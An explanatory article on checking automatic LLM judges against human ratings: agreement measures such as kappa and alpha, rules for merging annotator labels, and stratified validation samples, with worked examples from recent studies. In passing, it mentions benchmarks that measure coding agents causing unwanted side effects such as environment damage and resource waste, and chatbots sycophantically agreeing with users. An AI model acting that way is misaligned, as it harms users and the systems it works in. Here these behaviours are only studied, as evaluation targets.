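# Merging annotators' ratings into one human reference, and validating automatic evaluation on small stratified samples

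## How an automatic judge is checked against human ratings

Developers of AI systems need to judge the quality of the systems' outputs, such as whether an answer is acceptable, whether a summary omits something important, or which of two replies a reader would prefer. People used to supply nearly all of these ratings, but rating thousands of outputs by hand is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use a large language model (LLM) as an automatic judge, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model receives each output with written instructions and returns a label or a score. Its labels can be too generous, inconsistent or wrong, so researchers usually compare them with human ratings on a small set of outputs before they rely on the judge's other labels.

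### From a pool of outputs to a decision

Suppose a university group wants to know how often a chatbot gives acceptable answers to students' questions. The group has a pool of 5,000 answers, each of which is one item. The automatic judge labels every answer as acceptable or not acceptable. The group then draws a validation sample of 100 answers, and three graduate students, the annotators, each label all 100. They follow written instructions and don't see the judge's labels or one another's. The group merges the three labels for each answer into one, in this case by majority vote, and these merged labels are the human reference. It then calculates an agreement figure between the reference and the judge's labels. If the figure looks high enough, the group trusts the judge on the other 4,900 answers, which no person has read.

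In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe this sequence as the standard way to validate a judge. The merged label is usually called a "gold label", and they dispute its underlying assumption that every item has one correct rating.

Published checks are much like the example. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of unwanted side effects caused by AI coding agents, three annotators with experience in AI research labelled 200 randomly chosen agent runs. They gave each run a 1 or a 0 for each of four kinds of misbehaviour, and the majority vote became the human label. Some studies don't merge ratings. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 32,340 chatbot responses to users who disputed an answer. One expert labelled 320 of them, about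 1 percent, and that expert's labels alone were the human reference. A second expert labelled 100 of those 320.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, is the simplest measure and one of the most common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automatic judges in medicine, found 13 studies that reported raw agreement between judge and experts, with values from 0.66 to 0.96 and a median of 0.83. The weakness of raw agreement is that it includes agreement by chance, so two raters who each chose between two labels by tossing a coin would still agree on about half the items.

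Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement. In the chatbot example, let the judge and the merged student label fall out as follows:

| | Reference: acceptable | Reference: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Judge: not acceptable | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (40 + 40) / 100 = 0.80. For chance agreement, take how often each rater uses each label and suppose that the two label independently. Both would say "acceptable" on 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of the items and "not acceptable" on another 0.25, which makes 0.50 in all. Kappa is then

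κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

By chance alone, the judge and the human reference would disagree on half of the items. They disagree on 60 percent fewer items than that, which gives a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

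McHugh (2012), in a guide for health researchers, points out that kappa's chance term would be right if both raters guessed on every item, independently, at rates close to their overall label frequencies. Trained annotators don't do this, so kappa may subtract too much. McHugh advises reporting both kappa and raw percent agreement.

### When one label is rare

The size of the correction depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose the chatbot is good and most of its answers are acceptable:

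| | Reference: acceptable | Reference: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Judge: not acceptable | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judge and the reference still agree on 80 answers, but chance agreement is now 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05.

If the group wants the judge to find bad answers, the low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the judge caught 2 of the 12 and raised 10 false alarms. A judge that labelled every answer acceptable without reading any would match the reference on 88 of the 100 answers, more than the judge in the table does, and its kappa would be exactly 0. But kappa is misleading in comparisons between data sets, because a judge can score 0.60 on one and 0.05 on the other while disagreeing with people equally often.

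Real ratings show the same swing. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) compared two veterinary examiners' decisions on whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding, based on their left eyes. Both examiners passed 52 dogs, both rejected one, and they split on seven. Raw agreement was 88 percent and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues kept the seven disagreements but rearranged the rest into 27 joint passes and 26 joint rejections, kappa rose to 0.77. They suggest also reporting agreement for each label separately, calculated as twice the number of cases where both raters used the label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For the real left eyes, this gives 94 percent for "pass" and 22 percent for "reject", which shows how poorly the examiners agreed on rejections.

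A low kappa is not always due to rare positive cases. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, all three automatic judges had kappas within 0.02 of zero on two kinds of misbehaviour, damage to the computing environment and waste of resources. The paper attributes this largely to the scarcity of positive cases in most of its tasks, which is plausible. But scarcity does not explain the results on whether an agent had read the right files. Those violations occurred in 52 and 60 percent of runs in two of the paper's configurations, and against the same human labels the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.08. This looks like a real difference between judges. The full table of counts is needed to tell whether a kappa of zero comes from rare positive cases or from a weak judge.

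### Measures for other kinds of rating

Basic kappa handles two raters and unordered labels, but many rating tasks have more raters, missing ratings, or scores instead of labels.

| Measure | Ratings it suits | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Labels, two raters | Agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels, two raters; weighted form for ordered scores | Hard to compare when label frequencies differ |
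| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels or scores, any number of raters, missing ratings | Value depends on the chosen distance between ratings |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, two or more raters | Several versions with different meanings |
| Rank correlation | Orderings of items or systems, two raters | Size of the differences |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Quadratic weights penalize a two-point difference between the judge and the human reference four times as heavily as a one-point difference.

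Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For plain labels, each mismatch counts as 1. For scores, a mismatch can count more the further apart the scores are. Alpha is the natural choice for measuring agreement among the three students, particularly if one of them skipped some answers. When two annotators label everything, alpha is nearly the same as kappa. The first table above gives an alpha of 0.602 and a kappa of 0.600, because alpha pools both raters' labels before calculating chance disagreement and adjusts for sample size. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, treats the two as identical in this case.

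The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences between raters or noise. One version measures consistency and another measures absolute agreement. If one student scores every answer exactly ten points below another, the first is 1 and the second is lower. Separate versions also measure the reliability of one rater's score and of the average over several raters, and the average is normally more reliable.

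Rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, so the ten-point offset would not affect it. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two raters' ranks.

No single number fully measures how well an automatic judge agrees with human ratings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends pairs of figures, such as kappa with accuracy for each label, or an intraclass correlation with the average size of the error.

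### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Researchers tend to describe a kappa value with a word, usually from the scale in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The scale's labels are "poor" (below 0), "slight" (0 to 0.20), "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60), "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) and "almost perfect" (0.81 to 1). Landis and Koch introduced the scale to discuss one example, two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and called its divisions "clearly arbitrary".

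Other authors set different cutoffs. McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate for health research. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, which follows McHugh's scale, labels values above 0.40 "weak" and values above 0.60 "moderate". In *BLUEX v2*, a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) place their judge's kappa of 0.69 firmly in the "substantial" range, but on McHugh's scale it is "moderate". *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, takes the sounder view that how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. The bands also ignore label frequencies and sampling error. Label frequencies moved the veterinary kappa from "slight" to "substantial" with no change in the number of disagreements, and the 95 percent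 confidence interval around the "slight" value of 0.18 ran from just below 0 to 0.38.

### Three questions behind one figure

A validation study usually ends with one agreement figure, which measures how well the judge's labels match the human reference item by item. The figure does not show whether people agree with one another or whether the judge's totals for a system are right, though readers often assume it does.

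In the chatbot example, the agreement of 0.80 does not show how often the students agreed with each other. The merged labels would look the same whether the students were unanimous on all 100 answers or split two to one on 30 of them. Careful studies therefore also calculate agreement among the annotators. Santos and colleagues had two reviewers apply 200 yes-or-no grading criteria. The reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and the judge agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64. However one labels a kappa of 0.69, the judge agreed less with each reviewer than the reviewers did with each other.

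Alnasser and colleagues found the reverse, with agreement of 0.67 between judge and expert and 0.58 between the two experts. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, and the judge was compared with only one person, so they don't establish that the judge outdoes a human expert. On the hardest category, how far a chatbot had retreated from its original claim, the judge scored 0.52 and the second expert 0.54. Both scores rose to 0.67 when the four possible labels were merged into "kept" and "dropped", so the fine distinctions were hard for the judge and the experts alike.

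Some researchers use this comparison to decide whether to trust the judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with labels merged from five experts. On whether a proposed law was merely memorised, the judge's kappa was 0.77, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 found between pairs of experts. The paper cites such results as support for using its judges at scale. This standard is better than a verbal band because it adjusts to the difficulty of the task. However, the judge's kappa measures agreement with a merged label, while the experts' kappas measure agreement between individuals. The paper also gives the judge's kappa with each expert separately, which ranges from 0.66 to 0.88. Agreement among annotators also doesn't make their labels right. As James stresses, it shows that they apply the instructions consistently, and bad instructions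 can produce consistent labels.

Item-level agreement is least informative about totals. In the first table, the 20 disagreements cancel out, so the judge and the reference both find 50 acceptable answers. Suppose instead that all 20 were answers the judge accepted and the students rejected. Raw agreement would still be 0.80, and kappa would rise slightly to 0.62, which would lift the judge from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement. But the judge would find 60 acceptable answers where the students found 40. Guerdan and colleagues therefore measure this difference separately, subtracting the share of items people put in a category from the share the judge puts there. The judge that Santos and colleagues tested erred mostly in one direction, by crediting answers with meeting criteria that the reviewers said they had missed. They consider leniency the better kind of error for a benchmark meant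 to rank models. That holds only if the judge is about equally lenient with every model, and the published scores will be too high either way.

Conversely, a judge that agrees poorly with people on single items can still rank systems almost correctly, because its errors average out over hundreds of comparisons unless they favour particular systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges reassess 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Kappa with the users' votes ranged from only 0.05 to 0.30, partly because the judges declared ties in 12 to 22 percent of cases, while the sample contained no tied votes. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the nine systems and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The best two judges, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, put 34 of the 36 pairs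 of systems in the users' order. The worst put 21 in that order, close to the 18 expected by chance.

A judge can rank items much as a human does and still misjudge the size of the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contains a raw reconstruction from machine code and a version tidied by a language model. The two rankings correlated at 0.77, but the gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. One human rater is not enough to tell which estimate was closer to the truth. When the human labels are more trustworthy, the validation sample can be used to correct the judge's totals as well as to check the judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this by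 estimating the judge's systematic error from the sample.

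## How published studies merge ratings and choose their samples

Validation studies from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in who supplies the human reference and how many items it covers. Six of them illustrate the range, but they are not a random sample, so they don't show how common each practice is.

In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) evaluated AI systems that write the related-work section of a scientific paper. Their judges decided which of two versions was better organised, which facts were essential and which earlier papers the section had to cite. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader to detect sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who should have been corrected. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in descriptions of cellular pathways, asked AI agents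 to repair them, and had a judge check whether each error remained. A second judge checked pathways the agents had reconstructed from partial information. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a judge to classify mistakes in AI-written citations. The other two studies are *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, whose judges assess formulas proposed by language models, and Alnasser and colleagues' study of disputed chatbot answers.

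In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa and α is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Study | Annotators | Items and sampling | Merging rule | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 11 computer science PhD students | Over 300 ratings across three tasks; for one task, students chose the papers | Majority | 71%, 83% and 66% | None given |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, stage 1 | Three authors | 299 responses | Majority, after discussion | 92%, κ 0.84 | κ 0.81 to 0.94, after discussion |
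| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, stage 2 | Five people experienced with rules for AI behaviour | 99 items from a hand-picked collection | One label settled by discussion | 93% | None given |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Five domain experts | 135 per judge, stratified | Majority, otherwise median | κ 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 | κ 0.62–0.88, 0.82–0.91 and 0.74–0.90 |
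| Alnasser and colleagues | One expert; a second for 100 items | 320, stratified | None | κ 0.67 overall, 0.52 on the fate of the original claim | κ 0.58 overall, 0.54 on the fate of the original claim |
| Dobrowolska and colleagues, repairs | Two senior biology experts | 20, stratified | Error only if both flag it | α 0.90 | α 0.90 |
| Dobrowolska and colleagues, reconstructions | Two annotators | 27 steps from five random pathways | Consensus of the two | α 0.41 to 0.69 | α 0.63 to 0.93 |
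| Rao and Callison-Burch | One author | 521 citation fields, stratified | None | 80%, κ 0.67 | None given |

### From several ratings to one label

Majority voting is the most common rule in these studies, which mostly collected labels. Numerical scores are usually averaged. In the scientific-laws benchmark, five experts always produce a majority on yes-or-no questions, but they also use a five-level scale to score how much of a hidden formula a model recovered. Scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have no majority, so the reference is the median, 0.5.

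Some teams discuss their disagreements before voting on a label. In the first stage of the sycophancy check, three authors labelled the 299 responses independently, discussed the cases on which they differed, and then finalised their own labels, keeping their original view if they were still unconvinced. The majority of the final labels became the reference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the high kappas among the three authors do not measure independent agreement, because discussion makes labels more alike. In the second stage, annotators and authors discussed the disagreements together and agreed on a single label for each item.

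Dobrowolska and colleagues used a stricter rule for their two experts, counting a planted error as still present only if both flagged it. On 20 yes-or-no items, an alpha of 0.90 corresponds to one disagreement. The published alphas therefore imply that the judge matched one expert on every item but differed from the merged reference on one. This can only happen if the judge and that expert both flagged an error that the other expert did not, which the strict rule recorded as "no error". If one flag had been enough, the judge's alpha would have been 1.

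The team's rule is conservative about declaring errors, as the team says, but it also favours the AI agents, because errors count against them. The annotators disagreed on one item in 20, so the rule makes little difference here. With annotators who disagree more often, the choice between requiring both to flag an error and accepting a flag from either could noticeably change an error rate.

Patel and colleagues describe a majority vote for the citation task, but most of the labels probably came from one student each. Each student was asked to choose a paper and pick at least six references that its related-work section needed and at least six that it could do without. Eleven students with six of each would produce 66 important and 66 unimportant references, and the published percentages fit those counts.

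### What the votes looked like before merging

Few of the studies show how the judge performed on items that divided the annotators, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues do. Their grader matched the majority on 93 percent of the 269 responses with unanimous labels and on 79 percent of the 28 with a two-to-one split, so some of its apparent mistakes were on cases that the authors themselves found hard. Ambiguity does not explain why, in all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that the human majority had cleared. The grader found inappropriate agreement in 52 percent of responses, compared with 44 percent for the majority. The team therefore trusts differences between experimental conditions more than the absolute rates.

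Alnasser and colleagues can make a similar comparison on the 100 responses that two experts labelled. Where the experts agreed, the judge matched them in 84 to 96 percent of cases in most categories. The exception was the fate of the chatbot's original claim, where the judge matched the experts' shared label only 45 percent of the time. This is puzzling because items on which two people agree should be easier, yet on the full 320 responses the judge matched the first expert's label for this category 71 percent of the time. The smaller set may have contained an unusual share of difficult responses. Whatever the cause, this result makes the similar kappas of judge and experts in this category seem less reassuring.

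### How many items, and why that many

The samples range from 20 to 521 items, and most contain between 100 and a few hundred. The total number of ratings can overstate the evidence. Patel and colleagues collected more than 300 ratings, but their results for organisation are all multiples of one seventh, and those for essential facts are multiples of one twelfth. Agreement of 71 percent could therefore mean five out of seven pairs of texts, and 83 percent could mean ten out of twelve facts. Five out of seven is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 36 to 92 percent.

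Repeated measurements of the same material also inflate the apparent sample size. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied whether prompt wording changes a model's performance. They drew 50 questions at random from each of six data sets, posed each question with 12 prompt templates, and asked human annotators to mark the resulting 600 answers per data set. A majority vote settled the few disagreements. Depending on the data set, 52 to 88 percent of questions had the same result with all 12 templates, so the 600 answers carry much less information than answers to 600 different questions would.

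The same study also shows why readers should check what a kappa compares. Hua and colleagues report values of 0.67 to 0.79 for the individual data sets, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. They treat the prompt templates as the raters, so the values measure whether an answer stays right or wrong when the prompt changes, not whether the annotators agree.

The scientific-laws benchmark handles related items more carefully. Its judge of scientific validity made 892 checks on 135 formulas, and errors in checks on the same formula may be correlated. The paper therefore calculates the confidence interval by resampling whole formulas instead of single checks.

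Few studies explain their sample size. Dobrowolska and colleagues checked only 20 pathways because their experts had to read each one in full to decide whether an error remained, and they had no time for more. They reasonably describe the result as a sanity check. Rao and Callison-Burch checked 15 percent of the 3,476 labels their judge had assigned. In a large pool, though, the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the percentage.

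Several headline results also lack intervals, including those of DeepScholar-Bench, *Tiny Moves* and the citation study. The sycophancy grader's 92 percent does have a 95 percent interval, which runs from 88 to 95 percent. The validity judge in the scientific-laws benchmark has a kappa of 0.82, equal to the lowest value between any two experts, but its interval extends down to 0.77, so the judge may agree with the experts slightly less well than they agree with one another.

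### What stratification does to the figure

Four of the six studies stratified at least one sample, usually to include uncommon cases. The scientific-laws benchmark has the clearest design. Its team took 15 items from each of nine language models and spread each model's items evenly across the judge's scores. A proportional sample might have contained very few of the rarer scores. Taking the same number of items from each model allows a comparable check on strong and weak models, and spreading them evenly across scores keeps one common label from dominating kappa.

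The drawback, as the paper acknowledges, is that the result describes the sample and not the benchmark's full output. An estimate for the full output would need sampling weights, because a sampled item from a rare group represents fewer items than one from a common group. The headline agreement figures in the four stratified studies don't use these weights.

The citation study shows how much a sample's composition can affect overall agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch stratified by the judge's label and by the part of the citation, such as the title, year or page numbers. The judge could label a wrong value as partly correct, taken from another paper, or fabricated. On the year field, it agreed perfectly with the human annotator. On publication type, it agreed on 2 of 39 items, with a kappa of zero. The overall kappa was 0.67, and it would have been higher for the same judge if the sample had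 contained more years and fewer publication types.

Most of the disagreement between the judge and the annotator came from publication types and preprint identifiers. The judge labeled every wrong publication type a fabrication, while the annotator accepted related types as partly correct. The judge also treated a preprint's identifier as belonging to another paper, while the annotator treated the preprint as a version of the same work. Kappa was 0.67 on the full task, 0.77 without publication types, and 0.84 without publication types or identifiers. Simple matching rules had already settled about 94 percent of the fields, so replacing the judge's labels with the human ones in the sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

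### Students, authors and experts

Graduate students can assess technical material that most people cannot, and they are usually easier to recruit in numbers than senior researchers. DeepScholar-Bench used 11 students from four North American universities. Judging whether a related-work section is well organised, or whether it can omit a particular paper, takes some knowledge of the field, which a doctoral student in computer science has for many computer science papers. The benchmark's later set of 200 papers extends to physics, biology and economics, where the same students would be a less obvious choice.

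Letting students choose papers they knew well probably improved their labels. But each student also picked references that were clearly needed or clearly dispensable, and could leave out the debatable ones, so the task was probably easier than labelling a complete reference list. Even so, the judge missed about half of the references that the students considered important. Patel and colleagues count the 66 percent agreement on this task as support for their judge. Since half of the human labels were "important", chance would give 50 percent agreement, and kappa is only about 0.32.

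Authors know best what a label is supposed to mean, which is valuable for a concept as hard to pin down as inappropriate agreement. Even after discussion, one author of the sycophancy study found it in 139 of the 299 responses and another in 110. But authors also have an interest in a good result, and their ratings may reflect the same unwritten assumptions as the instructions they gave the judge. A high score shows that the judge applies the authors' definition, but it is weaker evidence that other people would apply it the same way. The second stage of the sycophancy check added five other annotators, which helps, although the authors took part in settling the annotators' disagreements.

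Relying on a single author's labels also makes it harder to tell the judge's errors from unclear instructions. In the citation study, 37 of the 102 disagreements came from one reading of the guideline on publication types. A second annotator might have read the guideline as the judge did, which would have suggested that the instructions, not the judge, caused those 37 disagreements.

Experts are hard to replace when a rating depends on specialist facts. When Dobrowolska and colleagues compared labels on the reconstructed pathways, they found that the judge had rejected some descriptions for naming a specific protein where the reference database named its whole family. The annotators accepted these descriptions as reasonable examples of a well-known process. An annotator without training in biology would have struggled to defend either choice. Even with specialist knowledge, the two annotators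 reached an alpha of only 0.63 on whether a description contained the right products of a reaction.

Studies can also use the word "expert" broadly. In the scientific-laws benchmark, five experts each labelled all 135 items for every judge. The items came from six scientific domains, so the experts must often have worked outside their own specialities. The annotation screen made this easier by showing the published formula, the hidden formula or a checklist beside the model's answer.

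In several of these studies, the human raters worked from the judge's instructions. The experts in *Tiny Moves* received the judge's exact prompt, and Alnasser and colleagues gave their annotators the codebook behind the judge's prompts. Shared instructions make the comparison fair, but agreement between judge and annotator then cannot reveal faults in the instructions.

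## What voting, averaging and discussion do to individual ratings

When the three students disagree about a chatbot answer, the group needs a rule for combining their labels into one. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) explain in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* that merging works because mistakes tend to cancel out if annotators err independently and share no bias. Braylan and colleagues advise caution when an item has many equally valid labels, since merging keeps one and discards the rest.

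The usual rules make different further assumptions:

| Rule | Merged result | Suits cases where |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The label most annotators chose | Most annotators are right about most items |
| Unanimity | Positive only if every annotator says so | False alarms are the main worry |
| Any flag | Positive if at least one annotator says so | Annotators overlook things but rarely imagine them |
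| Mean | The average score | Steps on the scale are equal and errors balance out |
| Median | The middle score | A few scores may be badly wrong |
| Tie-breaker | A third person's label where two disagree | Two people who agree are usually right |
| Discussion | The label the group settles on | Members follow the best argument, not the senior person |

### The gain from a majority vote

Suppose each of three students labels 80 percent of answers correctly, and they make mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least two students are right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any one of the three could be the student who is wrong. The total is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so taking the majority label reduces the error rate from 20 to 10.4 percent. With five such students, the majority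 would be right 94.2 percent of the time.

If each of three annotators is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is higher than p only if p is above one half. If annotators are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If they are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time, or 31.7 percent with five annotators.

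Annotators who are accurate overall can still be wrong more often than right on one kind of item. If three annotators each accept 60 percent of the answers that contain a subtle factual error, and they err independently, their majority vote accepts 64.8 percent of those answers. Braylan and colleagues warn that merging can amplify a bias in this way.

A majority vote also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe a case in which most annotators guess at random and the majority keeps making errors however large the group becomes. A statistical model that weights annotators by their estimated accuracy recovers the right labels in that case, but it can do worse when its assumptions are wrong, whereas majority voting is robust to such errors. Some researchers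 keep the share of votes for each label, known as a soft label, instead of picking a winner. This preserves the disagreement, but careless and biased annotators distort vote shares too, as Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022) note in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

The 89.6 percent figure depends on the students making errors independently. If all three misread the instructions the same way and mislabel the same 20 percent of answers, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single student.

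Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose an unclear instruction leads all three students to mislabel the same 10 percent of answers. Their other mistakes are independent, and each student is right on 80 percent of answers overall. The majority is then right on 86.9 percent of answers, and adding students who follow the same instruction cannot raise that above 90 percent.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. If the correlation between any two annotators' errors is c, the share of n votes varies by chance as much as the share of n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent votes would. With a correlation of 0.3, three votes are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand are equivalent to about ten. A larger group still approaches the right answer, only more slowly,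 if annotators remain more likely to be right than wrong whatever influences they share. But extra votes don't help where a shared influence makes most annotators wrong.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured this shortfall in people. They taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans, then simulated majority votes by grouping the novices' individual diagnoses in threes. Among 84 novices who had no help from AI, average accuracy was 67.8 percent. Majority votes would have reached 75.6 percent if the errors had been independent, but they reached only 70.5 percent, about a third of the expected gain. In a second experiment, novices without AI help averaged 77.8 percent and their majority votes 82.1 percent, against a predicted 87.4 percent.

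The novices' mistakes clustered on the same scans. When one novice in the first experiment misread a scan, on average about 57 percent of the other 83 had misread it too, although novices misread only 32 percent of scans overall. Some scans may have been harder than others, which could produce this pattern without any shared misunderstanding. Most validation samples also mix easy and hard items, so the textbook calculation probably overstates the gain from voting for them too.

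Training can improve individual ratings more than it improves the merged label. Novices who trained with an AI system and then worked without it were right on 71.0 percent of scans. Their majority votes were right on 73.3 percent, compared with the 79.7 percent expected if their errors were independent. This gap was larger than the one for novices who trained without AI.

### How the rule changes the share of positives

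Suppose the students flag answers they consider unacceptable. For ten answers, their flags look like this:

| Answer | Student A | Student B | Student C | Any flag | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| 2 | flag | flag | – | flag | flag | – |
| 3 | flag | – | flag | flag | flag | – |
| 4 | – | – | flag | flag | – | – |
| 5 | flag | – | – | flag | – | – |
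| 6 | – | flag | – | flag | – | – |
| 7 to 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Share flagged | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The same ratings give the chatbot a failure rate of 60, 30 or 10 percent, depending on the rule used to merge them. A judge that flagged 30 percent of answers would look too lenient under the rule that gives 60 percent and too harsh under the rule that gives 10 percent.

The best rule depends on the mistakes annotators make. Suppose 10 percent of answers are truly unacceptable, and each of three students independently catches 70 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the good answers. A majority vote then flags 8.5 percent of all answers, close to the true 10 percent. Unanimity flags only 3.4 percent, because a bad answer passes if even one student misses it. The any-flag rule catches nearly every bad answer, but it flags 23 percent of all answers, and more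 than half of those flags are false alarms. With five students, it would flag 30 percent. A failure rate based on unanimity or on any flag is hard to interpret unless the study gives the number of annotators.

The gap can be as wide in real data. Martín-Morató and Mesaros (2021), in *What is the ground truth?*, had 133 students label 3,930 ten-second recordings of public places, with five students for each recording. The any-flag rule labelled 2,560 recordings as containing footsteps, while a majority vote labelled 859. For announcement jingles, the counts were 116 and 8. The students ticked the sounds they heard on a list of ten, and an unticked sound counted as absent, so an unticked box could mean that a student was sure there were no footsteps or just forgot to tick it. That is a reason to give a tick more weight than a missing tick. But we can't tell which count is closer to the truth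 without knowing what was in the recordings. A model that weighted the students by estimated reliability labelled 1,969 recordings as containing footsteps.

Researchers also sometimes keep only the items on which all annotators agreed, which can discard most of the sample. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), five online workers labelled each of 2,000 tweets, and all five agreed on 415, or 21 percent. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of tweets about jobs, in which 65 percent of labels were unanimous. Filtering this way removes mainly the items that people find hard, so the remaining items are an easier test for a judge than the original sample.

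### Ties and three-way splits

For *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that find flaws in code, three annotators each gave 600 items one of two labels. They disagreed on 57 items, and majority voting settled all of them because three votes between two labels cannot tie. If one annotator abstains, the remaining two votes can tie. Abstentions left only two votes on two of the 299 responses that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to check their sycophancy grader, but the remaining annotators agreed both times.

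With more than two labels, three annotators can give three different answers. Suppose the students choose between "correct", "partly correct" and "wrong". Each picks the right label 60 percent of the time and each of the other two 20 percent of the time. If they choose independently, they give three different labels to 6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 14.4 percent of answers, where 6 is the number of ways to distribute three labels among three students. The majority is right on 64.8 percent of answers and wrong on the remaining 20.8 percent.

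Software sometimes breaks ties by an arbitrary rule. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) merges labels from eleven language models and breaks ties in alphabetical order. In the chatbot example, this rule would label every tied item "acceptable", which comes before "not acceptable". Choosing at random avoids favouring one label but adds noise. Dropping tied items removes difficult cases from the sample.

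Other teams send these items back to people. In *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system for assessing suicide risk in counselling messages, the annotators discussed any message that received three different labels. For *ReportLogic* (2026), which evaluates the reasoning in AI-written research reports, an expert with a doctorate decided such cases. The expert also stepped in when a disagreement seemed to come from real ambiguity, which a two-to-one vote would have hidden.

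A tie-breaker can also save work. Suppose two students label every answer and a third labels only the ones they disagree on. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the first two agree on the right label for 64 percent of answers, agree on the wrong one for 4 percent, and disagree on 32 percent. The third student settles 80 percent of the disagreements correctly, so the final accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6 percent. This equals the accuracy of a three-way vote but takes an average of 2.32 ratings per answer instead of 3. Replacing the third student with an expert who is right 95 percent of the time would raise the accuracy to 94.4 percent. In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because answers that two people disagree on tend to be harder for the third as well. The expert also never sees the 4 percent of answers on which both students made the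 same mistake.

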